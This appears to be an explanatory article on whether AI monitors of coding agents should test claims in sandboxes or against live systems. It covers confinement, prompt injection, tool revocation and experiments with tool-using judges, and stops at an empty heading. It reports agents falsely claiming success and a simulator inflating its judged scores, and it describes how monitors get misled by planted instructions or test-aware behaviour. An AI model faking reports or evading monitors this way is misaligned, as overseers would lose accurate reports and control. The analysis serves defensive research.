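# Sandboxed and live tool access for AI monitors

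## AI monitors, their tools and what a sandbox is

An AI monitor is a model that reviews the actions of another AI agent and flags, blocks or reports those that look wrong. The agent is usually a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands, send messages and call other companies' services, often for hours without a person watching each step. People cannot read everything these agents do, and more of their actions now have consequences. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

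The simplest design is a transcript-only monitor, which sees only the record of what the agent wrote, did and received. A tool-using monitor can also run code, search records or query systems before it gives a verdict. Tools let a monitor test claims it would otherwise have to accept, but they also let it break things and expose it to material that someone may have planted to mislead it. A mistake does little harm if the tools run on an isolated copy, but it can do more on a system that people are using.

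### Before an action and after it

Some monitors approve or deny an agent's actions before they happen. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs most of its commands inside an isolated environment, and a separate model reviews its requests to act outside it. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside, and the reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the environment, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could carry them out there, or write a request that looks harmless.

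Other monitors read transcripts of finished work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies do this with the agents they use internally. Human reviewers examine what the monitor flags and decide how to respond. Such a monitor cannot prevent the first harmful action, but the faster it works, the more it can limit the damage. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection.

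Before an action, a monitor can check whether the user authorised it but can only predict its effects. After the action, the monitor can check the actual effects, but the action may already have caused harm.

A gatekeeper may see less than the full transcript. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which screens the actions of the coding agent Claude Code, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. Both are untrusted input, meaning material that the monitored agent or an outsider could have written to influence its reader. But without them, if the agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent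 looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic also lists honest mistakes among the dangers, such as an agent assuming that a shared resource is a test one. The command would be the same for either resource, so the command alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

Anthropic has since begun to supply some facts of this sort, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the system checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. After changes that mainly added such context, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but detection also improved on a set that Apollo had held back.

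### What a transcript leaves open

A careful reader can catch many false reports from the transcript alone. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour that arises without an attacker, uses the category "state false report" for cases where a tool returns a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome and the agent reports success. For example, an email tool returns an error and the agent tells the user that the message was sent, or an upload tool reports three files saved and two failed and the agent says all five were saved.

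*Claim Laundering* (2026) uses the term "record-state mismatch" for a case in which the record suggests an outcome that an observation of the environment does not support. For example, an agent's log may list an action that had no effect, because the entry shows only the attempt. Detecting the mismatch requires checking the environment after the action. A transcript-only monitor can detect it only if the agent made that check and the transcript preserved what it saw.

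Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they identified in 20,574 sessions with coding agents, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They counted claims that go beyond the evidence as well as claims that the evidence refutes, so the figure is not a rate of falsehoods.

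In a separate part of their study, Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The researchers could not classify what had gone wrong in 56 of these, about one in seven. They had the whole conversation, the tool records and the agent's admission, but these did not establish the state of the work at the time.

In one of their cases, the problem arose in an ordinary bug fix. A user reported missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. But the new code discarded every instruction to the database because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. A monitor might have found the fault by reading the code very closely, but running it would have been quicker and more reliable.

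Monitors also need to read transcripts well, and the evidence on how well they do is mixed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows otherwise. Five language models read transcripts of simulated customer-service work and judged whether the task was done. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of false successes from true ones, no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65. The models tended to trust confident closing language. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained evidence that the models missed. Those models dated from 2024 and 2025, and better readers now exist. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra agreed closely with their human annotators, scoring 93.06%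 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, the annotators worked from the same records as the detector, so the score shows how well it reads those records but doesn't establish how often they are accurate.

Advani also found that false success made up 45% and 47% of failures in two domains where only the agent could act on the system, and 3% in a third where a simulated user could check the state for itself. The domains differ in other ways, and he says more environments should be tested before anyone draws a causal conclusion. The result still suggests that it helps to have checks that do not go through the agent.

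### A bug fix and a leaked key

In a constructed example, an online shop has a bug that charges customers twice if they press the "pay" button twice. The shop has also discovered that a file outsiders can read contains a secret key, a string of characters that lets software act on the shop's account with its payment service. A coding agent is given both problems and reports that it has fixed the bug and revoked the key.

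The monitor can test the bug fix without using the live shop. It copies the code, runs the copy in an isolated environment, simulates two quick presses and counts the charges the program tries to make. If it counts two, the agent's claim is false. If it counts one, that is good evidence that the fix works, though the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the copy resembles the shop.

A copy of the shop's code can't show whether the key still works, because that information is in the payment service's own database. The transcript may show that the agent sent a revocation request and received a reply that looked like success. But the agent may have revoked a different key or one belonging to a test account, or the service may have accepted the request and not yet acted on it. The obvious test is to try the key, but that sends a real request, with a real credential, to a company that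 handles real money.

Software companies already run checks like this. GitHub's *Validity checks* explains that when the code-hosting company finds a key or password in a customer's code, it sends the secret to the service that issued it to test whether it still works. The result determines which leaks need attention first. If GitHub has no such check for a secret, it marks the alert "unknown", which GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* says means the secret may be active.

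### Sandboxes and live systems

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can run without affecting anything outside it. For coding agents, the isolation usually covers files and network access. *Sandbox*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, describes a boundary that determines which files the agent can modify and whether its commands can reach the network. The operating system enforces this boundary, which also applies to any program the agent starts. The page distinguishes the boundary from approval, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it.

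A live system is in real use, so actions on it can affect its data, users or equipment. The shop's website and the payment service are live systems.

A sandbox's usefulness to a monitor depends on its containment, which is how well it keeps effects and communication inside, and its fidelity, which is how closely it behaves like the live system it stands for. Security engineers, who use sandboxes to open suspicious programs, care most about containment. People who test software need fidelity as well. According to the eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox*, a definition on a United States government health site, a sandbox for testing clinical decision software needs enough realistic data to mimic how the software would work in the clinic.

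Isolation and faithful testing can conflict. A payment page in a sealed sandbox can't reach a payment service. Connecting it to the real one makes the test more faithful but also opens a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic says that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation of its own coding sandbox.

An agent and its monitor may each have a sandbox. The agent's sandbox limits the damage the agent can do while it works, and the monitor uses its own to test what the agent produced. Srikumar and Nguyen dispute some people's argument that a strict enough agent sandbox makes monitoring unnecessary. They say that constraints rely on people predicting the failures, and that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted.

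A side effect is any change that a check causes beyond returning information. Side effects are easy to overlook in requests that only read. The usual way to fetch information on the web is a GET request, which counts as "safe" because the sender asks for no change. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference for web developers, notes that the server may still write a log entry or update its statistics. These changes don't matter for most requests, but a request that uses a leaked payment key might set off a fraud alarm or leave a trace that investigators later mistake for the thief's.

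### Six levels of access

A monitor's access to the world can be set out in six levels, from the least risky to the most.

1. Reading the transcript. The monitor changes nothing. It learns that the agent sent a revocation request and what reply the agent recorded. The danger is that untrusted input in the transcript misleads it.

2. Reading stored logs. Other systems keep their own records, such as a list of network connections, and an agent may find these harder to falsify than its own account. A network log could show that a request went to the payment service at the time the agent gave. But logs can contain private data, and they may be missing: Srikumar and Nguyen note that recording every step is too expensive for many firms and that the data sit with several parties who do not share them.

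3. Running code on a copy in a sandbox. This settles most of the question about the double charge. OpenAI has given an automated code reviewer this kind of access, with tools that range over the whole repository, and the investigating agents that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes can also run code in isolation. The code comes from the agent under suspicion, so everything rests on containment.

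4. Calling an emulated or test-mode tool. An emulated tool is a stand-in, often a language model, that returns plausible responses in place of the real tool. A test mode is a stand-in that the provider itself runs, with pretend cards and pretend money. Either lets the monitor follow a payment from start to finish. Neither contains the leaked key's true status, and an emulated tool may simply be wrong: Yang and colleagues cite a simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated tool responses, which raised its scores from a model judge without making it more accurate. A test mode carries a further risk, since a wrong address or a wrong key can turn a pretend request into a real one.

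5. Querying a live system. The monitor asks the payment service for information and requests no change. This is the lowest level at which it can learn directly whether the key still works.

6. Changing a live system. The monitor attempts a small charge with the key, or revokes the key itself. If the charge goes through, a refund can offset it, but the charge still happened; a later action of this kind, which offsets an effect that cannot be undone, is a compensating action. Revoking the key again sounds harmless, until the monitor picks the wrong key and the shop can no longer take payments.

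The order roughly reflects how much harm a mistake at each level can do to people and systems outside the test. But running hostile code in a poorly isolated sandbox can do more harm than a well-chosen query to a live service. Some systems also offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without executing it. Dry runs belong with the queries if they work as promised, and otherwise with the changes.

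A live check is any test that a monitor runs against a live system, whether the test only reads information or also changes something. The monitor can run at least two live checks on the leaked key. It can try the key on a harmless request, which requires it to hold the secret, or it can ask the service for a list of active keys, which may require an administrator's credential more powerful than the key being checked. If the harmless request is refused, that does not prove the key was revoked, because a network fault or a temporary block can also cause a refusal.

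GitHub keeps its own checks narrow, typically by making GET requests to the least intrusive endpoints a service offers and choosing ones that return no personal information. People set those rules before any particular key was found. An AI monitor with open network access would instead compose its own request just after reading a transcript that the suspect agent helped to write. The monitor doesn't need to take that risk to check the double charge, because it can do so well enough in a copy of the system, but checking the key may require the live system. Which checks need the live system, and on what terms should a monitor be allowed to make them?

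## Theoretical limits on what a sandboxed test can show

Two old problems in computer science help explain why a sandbox can answer the question about the double charge but not the one about the key, and why better engineering only partly removes this difference. The confinement problem is how to keep a program's information inside an isolated environment, and the output commit problem concerns messages that have already left one. A third problem, the confused deputy, explains why access to the live system carries its own danger. All three predate AI agents, so applying them to monitors takes some inference.

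### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. Even if the operating system stops the service from accessing anything the customer hasn't given it, the service can still harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent the leak by constraining the service so that it can send information only to the program that called it. When a monitor runs an agent's bug fix, the monitor is the customer and the fix is the service.

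Lampson sorted the escape routes into three kinds. Storage channels are files and similar records that the service can write and its owner can read. Legitimate channels are outputs with another purpose, such as the bill for the service, whose amount could carry a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are effects that nobody designed for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer, which another program can observe.

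Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would block all of these, but Lampson thought it impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The customer then has to trust the operating system, whose designers must find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. According to slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that covert channels were the hardest to close. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

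The online shop cannot confine the payment company's servers, so transitivity means it must either trust them or leave them out of its sandbox. If it leaves them out, the sandbox cannot show the key's status.

Even perfect confinement would not show whether a program works as advertised, which is the main thing a monitor has to determine. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a service that doesn't, short of certifying the program. He also warned that a program that works unconfined may fail when confined. A bug fix that fails in the sandbox may be a bad fix, or a good one that needs something the sandbox lacks.

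His definition also doesn't restrict what the service sends back to its caller. That made sense in his setting, where the caller needs the output. An AI monitor needs the output too, but it may be reading text that the suspected agent arranged for it to see.

### The output commit problem

Long-running programs often save copies of their state, called checkpoints, so that they can resume from the last one after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that programs within one system can roll back together, but they can't rely on the outside world to roll back with them. For example, a printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has given to a customer.

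This creates the output commit problem. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, despite any later failure. Otherwise it may restart from an earlier point with no record of having sent it. Incoming messages cause a similar problem because the outside world may be unable to resend them, so systems commonly save each one before the program processes it.

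A monitor might use a checkpoint to test an action. It would save the sandbox's state, let the action run, examine the result and restore the saved state. This works if every effect stays inside the sandbox. If the action makes a payment through an outside company, restoring the sandbox does not reverse the payment.

A system can also recover by replaying its past execution from a log. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that replay relies on the assumption that the system can identify every event whose outcome was not fixed in advance and record enough about it to repeat it. Their survey covers only programs that fail by stopping. It leaves out programs that keep running and misbehave, which are the main reason for having monitors.

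Replay assumes that an agent will repeat its actions exactly, but a language-model agent can act differently the second time without any ill intent. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint just before it made an irreversible request, such as a transfer at a simulated bank, and let it continue. The agent wrote the request again with a different reference number, and the bank, which used reference numbers to recognise duplicates, treated it as new. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 without one did. The experiment used one model and simulated services, so the rate may not carry over to other agents. But the fault lies in a safeguard designed for programs that repeat themselves exactly, and the researchers found reports of repeated tool calls and similar faults across 12 agent frameworks. A monitor that reruns an agent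 to find out what it did sees a second attempt, which may differ from the first and may repeat its effects.

### Four reasons a tool resists sandboxing

Another party may hold the state, as the payment company does for the key, and an earlier copy of that party's records may be out of date. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that the state an agent saw when it planned an action may have changed by the time the action takes effect. Copies can lag behind the original, a request can time out after the service has carried it out, and other users can change the same resource.

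Some of these changes are harmless. In one of their examples, an agent has read that a snapshot of data is approved for release. The snapshot may then get a new version number from a routine audit update, which leaves it fit for release, or from a failed validation, which makes the release unsafe. A monitor that sees only the version change can't tell which happened, but it could find out by querying the current approval. Even a live check only shows the state at the time it is made, since a key that is active at noon may be inactive a minute later.

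The effect may also be impossible to reverse. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that payments, sent messages and deleted files often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the systems it changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it classifies provide any way to roll back. A refund or other compensating action can offset some effects, but it "cannot prevent an irreversible send", as *Atomix* (2026), a design for more reliable tool use, puts it.

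*Cordon* (2026), another design for agents' tool use, also describes the trade-off between checking an action before it happens and checking it afterwards. A sandbox can partly ease this trade-off by letting the monitor watch the action run before it has any real effects, but only to the extent that the action runs the same way in the sandbox as it would live.

A sandbox can't show the result of an action when that result depends on how a real person or machine responds. It can show an email's wording and address, but not whether the customer will understand the email, ignore it or call the police. A real valve may be stuck even though the simulated one opens when a program tells it to. This limit can apply even when the action's effect is mild and easy to reverse. In a live test, the monitor can't reset the person afterwards, so someone who has read an alarming message will remember it when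 the next one arrives.

Finally, the system being tested may behave differently in the sandbox than it does live. This can be accidental, as when the shop's repaired code handles two simulated button presses correctly but fails when hundreds of customers pay at once. It can also be deliberate, if someone writes a program to behave well whenever it appears to be in a test environment. To rule that out, the sandbox would have to match the live system in everything the program can observe. Lampson doubted that anyone could list every route by which information leaves a complex system, and listing every clue that could reveal a test to a program looks no easier. Live checks can also mislead, because an agent that expects an inspection can keep things in order until it is over, and a service may treat a monitor's account differently from a customer's.

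Live access helps most with these limits when another party holds the state, because the monitor can often read that state without requesting a change. It helps least with an action that nobody can take back, since the only complete test of the action is to carry it out.

### How much a clean result is worth

The following example uses assumed numbers to show how these limits affect a verdict. One proposed action in ten would cause harm, and a live check flags 95% of the harmful ones. For 60% of harmful actions, the sandbox reproduces the conditions that reveal the harm, and it flags 95% of those actions, as the live check would. It misses the other 40%, so it flags 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of harmful actions overall. Both checks also flag 5% of harmless actions.

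| Per 1,000 actions (all numbers assumed) | Sandbox | Live check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 57 | 95 |
| Harmful actions missed | 43 | 5 |
| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless actions passed | 855 | 855 |
| Risk that an action with a clean result is harmful | 43 ÷ 898 = 4.8% | 5 ÷ 860 = 0.6% |

The sandbox test is worth running, since a clean result cuts the risk from 10% to about 4.8%. A clean live check cuts it to about 0.6%. Across all 1,000 actions the live check avoids 38 missed harms, or 3.8 percentage points. (The gap between 4.8% and 0.6% is wider than that because those two figures count only the actions that passed.)

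A better monitor would barely improve the sandbox result. If it caught every harm that the sandbox reproduced, it would flag 60% of harmful actions instead of 57%, and the remaining risk would fall only to 4.5%. Raising the share of conditions that the sandbox reproduces from 60% to 90% would cut the risk to 1.7%. Repeating the same test adds little information, because a condition missing from the first run is usually missing from the second.

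The 3.8 points must be weighed against the damage that live checks may do. They are the product of the prior chance of harm, the live check's detection rate and the share of cases that the sandbox fails to reproduce (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.038). Suppose a live check causes damage once in 10,000 times, which is also an assumed number, and that flagging a harmful action prevents the harm. The live check then does more good than harm on average unless the damage it causes is more than 380 times as bad as the harm it prevents (0.038 ÷ 0.0001 = 380).

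That margin shrinks when harmful actions are rarer. In the illustrative Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%, though a denied request was not necessarily harmful. If the prior chance that an action is harmful were 1%, the break-even figure would be 38, and at 0.1% it would be about 4. Routine live checks of low-risk actions are therefore much harder to justify than checks of actions that look suspicious.

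The number of checks also matters. A company that ran 10,000 live checks a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage, would average one damaging check a day. If the checks failed independently, about 37% of days would pass without damage. If they all relied on the same faulty rule, the company might see no damage for months and then have thousands of checks fail together. The average could be the same in both cases, but thousands of simultaneous failures would be much harder to repair.

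The 60% figure could describe two kinds of sandbox. One reproduces each claim's conditions on some runs and not on others. The other always works for six claims in ten and never works for the remaining four. The shop's two problems fit the second kind, and a clean sandbox result about the key would leave the risk at 10%.

In that case the monitor could reserve most of its live checks for the claims that need them. Out of 10,000 actions, it would test 6,000 in the sandbox and 4,000 on live systems. It would still flag 95% of harmful actions, and the expected number of damaging checks would fall from 1 to 0.4 a day. To do this, the monitor has to sort the claims correctly, and it can use the four reasons above as criteria.

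### The confused deputy

A fixed damage rate assumes that nobody is trying to make the check go wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a trusted program that damaged the system it served. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The operating system let the compiler write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

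Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the company, with no way to specify which authority to use. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved this, because the company could add new sensitive files and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

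His remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it.

A monitor checking the leaked key could repeat the compiler's mistake. Suppose it holds an administrator's credential for the shop's payment account and uses the agent's transcript to determine which key to test. If the transcript gives the wrong key, the monitor applies its broad authority to that key. A capability limited to looking up the status of the key the shop had identified would prevent this error.

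Language models are easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which did exactly what its code specified. They are open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in the data it reads. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats the problem as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, defences such as training a model to favour its instructions are attempts to impose a division between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the risk and its impact instead of hoping for a complete fix, and to consider not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

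A monitor's job is to read untrusted input, so it can't avoid exposure to instructions that the input may contain. The danger grows when the monitor also holds credentials, because it could use them to carry out those instructions. A sandbox with no credentials and no outside connection removes most of the monitor's power to do so.

A sandbox does not prevent the code being tested from misleading the monitor. The agent's code might print a false report that every test passed, and the monitor might accept it even if the sandbox works perfectly. If the monitor then approves a harmful action, the damage occurs on the live system.

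### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

One response is to stop the monitor from using powerful tools once it has read anything an attacker could have written. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states this as a formal rule. An ordinary program, here called a gate to distinguish it from an AI monitor, stands between a model and its tools. The gate keeps a set *C* of the tools that the model may use, and it follows three rules:

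- It allows a call to tool *t* only if *t* is in *C*.
- When the model reads a trusted input *v*, *C* becomes *C* ∪ *grantOn*(*v*), so the input may add tools.
- When the gate allows an untrusted read, *C* becomes *C* \ *revokeOnU*, which removes every tool on a list fixed in advance.

Suppose a monitor starts with a transcript reader, a code sandbox and a tool for querying the payment company, and *revokeOnU* contains only the query tool. After the monitor reads the transcript, it loses the query tool and keeps the other two. An instruction hidden in the transcript may still cause the model to attempt a query, but the gate will block it.

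Dongol proves that this rule prevents a certain class of leaks. The proof compares the real system with a reference system that has the same plan and gate but a model that never obeys untrusted content. The real system is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of a secret, some input to the reference system would also distinguish them. This definition allows disclosures that the task calls for and rules out those that only an injection makes possible.

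The theorem assumes that every tool an injection can call is on the revocation list and that no trusted input grants those tools back. It also assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Proof-checking software verified that the result follows from these assumptions, but this does not show that a real system meets them.

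Revoking a tool too late in a plan leaves room for an attack. In one of Dongol's examples, a plan reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send messages. An injected call can run before that last step. Giving tools back is also risky, because the old email may still be in the model's context. Dongol's rule for repeated tasks restores them only at the start of a fresh session that retains nothing the model took from untrusted content.

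A monitor reads the transcript to find out what needs checking, but once it has read the transcript, it can no longer use the tool to check. It could make the query first if the shop's records identify the key, or a person could approve a query after the monitor has read the transcript. Dongol finds that the approval has to cover the exact call, since an injected call can use up a general approval for the tool. Exact approval protects the content and order of messages, although their timing may still reveal information. The definition of security doesn't measure how useful the system remains, so a gate that denied every call would satisfy it.

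The theorem also doesn't apply to the monitors that most need it. It excludes agents whose model chooses every call, and tools whose reply depends on what the model asked, as in most live queries. It covers leaked secrets but not actions that do damage without revealing anything, such as revoking the wrong key, although removing the tool would prevent those too. Dongol also examines a model that has no tools and only answers questions about untrusted content. An injection can still corrupt that model's answer, much as a planted test result can corrupt a sandboxed monitor's verdict.

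### Probabilities that theory cannot supply

None of these arguments establishes how often things go wrong. Lampson's channels are possible routes for a leak, but their existence doesn't show how many programs use them. Dongol's model contains no probabilities, so a language model that obeys one injection in a million fails the same test as one that obeys them all. The 60% in the worked example is a placeholder for measured fidelity, which varies with the sandbox and the claim.

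The chance that a live check causes damage may be the hardest number to establish, because it should be small. Even if a company ran 10,000 independent checks without damage, the true rate could plausibly be 1 in 10,000, because that rate would produce the same clean record about 37% of the time. The company would need about 30,000 checks in a row without damage to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Those checks would also have to resemble future ones, and someone would have to notice any damage. Lampson observed that a customer whose data has leaked generally has no indication of it.

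## Experiments on whether tools make monitors more accurate

Most experiments on this question test judges, which are models that score or rank another model's work. Judges usually assess whether the work is correct, while monitors check whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. Both need to find out whether claims are true, so results for judges give a rough idea of how much tools might help a monitor. With tools, some judges improved by more than 30 percentage points and others got worse.

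### Reading the agent's files

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2024) gave three coding agents 55 small AI development tasks, which had 365 requirements in total. One task, for example, was to produce images with hidden text at a certain resolution and save them in a certain folder. Three experts spent 58 hours deciding which requirements each agent had met and another 28.5 hours resolving their disagreements.

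Zhuge and colleagues compared two automatic judges with the experts' consensus. One was a language model alone. The other was a language model with software modules that mapped the project's files, found those relevant to a requirement and read them. The researchers describe no module that ran the agents' code. They tested each judge with and without the record of the agent's steps.

| Agreement with the experts' consensus (%) | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
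|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 84.15 | 65.30 | 60.38 |
| Plain judge with the agent's record | 68.86 | 71.85 | 70.76 |
| File-reading judge | 88.52 | 83.88 | 90.44 |
| File-reading judge with the agent's record | 92.07 | 86.61 | 90.16 |
| Average single expert | 89.34 | 84.88 | 85.70 |

The modules made the largest difference with OpenHands, where agreement rose from 60.38% to 90.44%. The experts found that OpenHands had met 42.89% of the requirements, taken one at a time, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them 57% of the time. The plain judge's 60.38% was only slightly better. For MetaGPT, always answering "not met" would have given 78% agreement, only about 6 points below the plain judge's 84.15%.

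A transcript-only monitor has only the record of the agent's steps. Giving the plain judge this record improved its agreement with the experts on two of the agents but lowered it by 15 points on MetaGPT. The plain judge credited MetaGPT with 19.39% of the requirements without the record and 28.68% with it, while the experts credited it with 22.13%. The record may have made unfinished work look finished, much as confident closing language misled the models that Advani tested. The file-reading judge did better with MetaGPT's record than without it, perhaps because it could compare the record with the files.

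Zhuge and colleagues also added the modules one at a time for OpenHands. With only the module that answers questions about a requirement, the judge agreed with the experts 65.03% of the time. Agreement rose to 75.95% with a map of the project, 82.24% with the ability to read files, and 90.44% when the judge also found the right file first. The researchers left out two other modules because planning made the judge unstable and a memory of earlier verdicts let one mistake lead to others. Mistakes could also spread this way in a monitor that follows an agent for hours and builds on its own earlier conclusions.

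The file-reading judge cost $30.58 to run, close to the plain judge's $29.63, because the plain judge's material was not filtered for relevance. The file-reading judge took 118 minutes, while the plain judge took 11. A monitor that reviews finished work can tolerate such a delay more easily than one that must approve each action.

OpenAI found a similar benefit when it built its code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could also search the whole repository and run code. The reviewer with tools caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

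This comparison added both tools at once, so it doesn't show how much of the reviewer's gain came from running code. According to a summary of a talk by Trębacz (2025), also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, repository-wide context alone significantly outperforms reading the changed lines. Together with the file-reading results, this suggests that some of the gain came from seeing more of the code, which is less risky than running it.

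Trębacz and colleagues also give a formula for when a reviewer should raise an issue. The expected value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 20% chance of being right loses a minute on average, since 0.2 × 60 − 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −1. At 50% it gains 20 minutes. If using a tool raises the chance from 20% to 50%, the comment becomes worth reporting. If it lowers the chance, dropping the comment avoids a likely false alarm. A monitor's correct report may prevent a serious breach instead of saving an hour of work, which would justify reporting much weaker suspicions.

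### Running code

To gain from running code, a judge has to write a suitable test and interpret its output. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that some models can't do this well without training (*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*). They tested judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that covers general knowledge, science, maths, programming and following instructions. The judge has to prefer a correct response over an incorrect one, either by comparing the two or by scoring each separately.

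| Accuracy without special training (%) | Comparing, no code | Comparing, with code | Scoring, no code | Scoring, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8 | 78.0 | 61.9 | 67.1 |

Being able to run code barely changed how accurately the two small Qwen models compared responses, and it made both worse at scoring them. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, better at both tasks. But when Gemini compared responses on five other benchmarks, it did slightly worse with code on every one, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

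Xu and colleagues then trained the Qwen models to use code, with a method called TIR-Judge. The judge writes some reasoning and a short program, reads the program's output, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict. During training, a wrong verdict earned no reward. A correct verdict earned the full reward of 1 only if the judge followed the required format and its code ran without errors in at most three calls. Otherwise it earned 0.1. To earn the full reward on questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge also had to avoid using code.

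Xu and colleagues report that their trained judges beat text-only reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring responses and 7.7% when comparing them. Their best 8-billion-parameter judge reached 75.7% on comparisons, about the same as a text-only judge four times its size. The trained judges took no longer to run than the text-only ones because the researchers selected training examples with short reasoning and few tool calls.

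These gains combine the effects of training and code execution. To separate them, the researchers trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code did better at reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety questions. The reward had discouraged using code on safety questions, so the experiment can't show whether a judge could learn to use code well on them.

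One of their examples shows a kind of claim that code can easily check. A user asks for a letter in all capitals with at least 40 Os, and the judge has to choose between two attempts. The trained judge wrote a program that found 58 and 60 Os, but also some lower-case letters in the second attempt, so it chose the first. An untrained Qwen model without code counted 23 and 20, rated both attempts as failures, and chose the second. Newer models may count better by reading, but counting with a program is still reliable and takes little compute.

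In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gain without training a model. They collected 310 competition-level programming problems and paired a correct solution to each with a failed attempt by GPT-4. One text-only judge using GPT-4o with a detailed prompt chose the correct solution 38% of the time. When the researchers added a tool that wrote tests, ran them and reported its conclusion, accuracy rose to 72%. A judge using the older GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71%.

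All the text-only judges scored between 26% and 42% on these problems, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured the style of GPT-4's solutions because the judges were from the same model family. If so, running the code helped partly by removing this bias. A monitor that shares its underlying model with the agent it watches might have the same bias, and so might gain more from running a test than a monitor from another company.

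### Searching the web and inspecting an app
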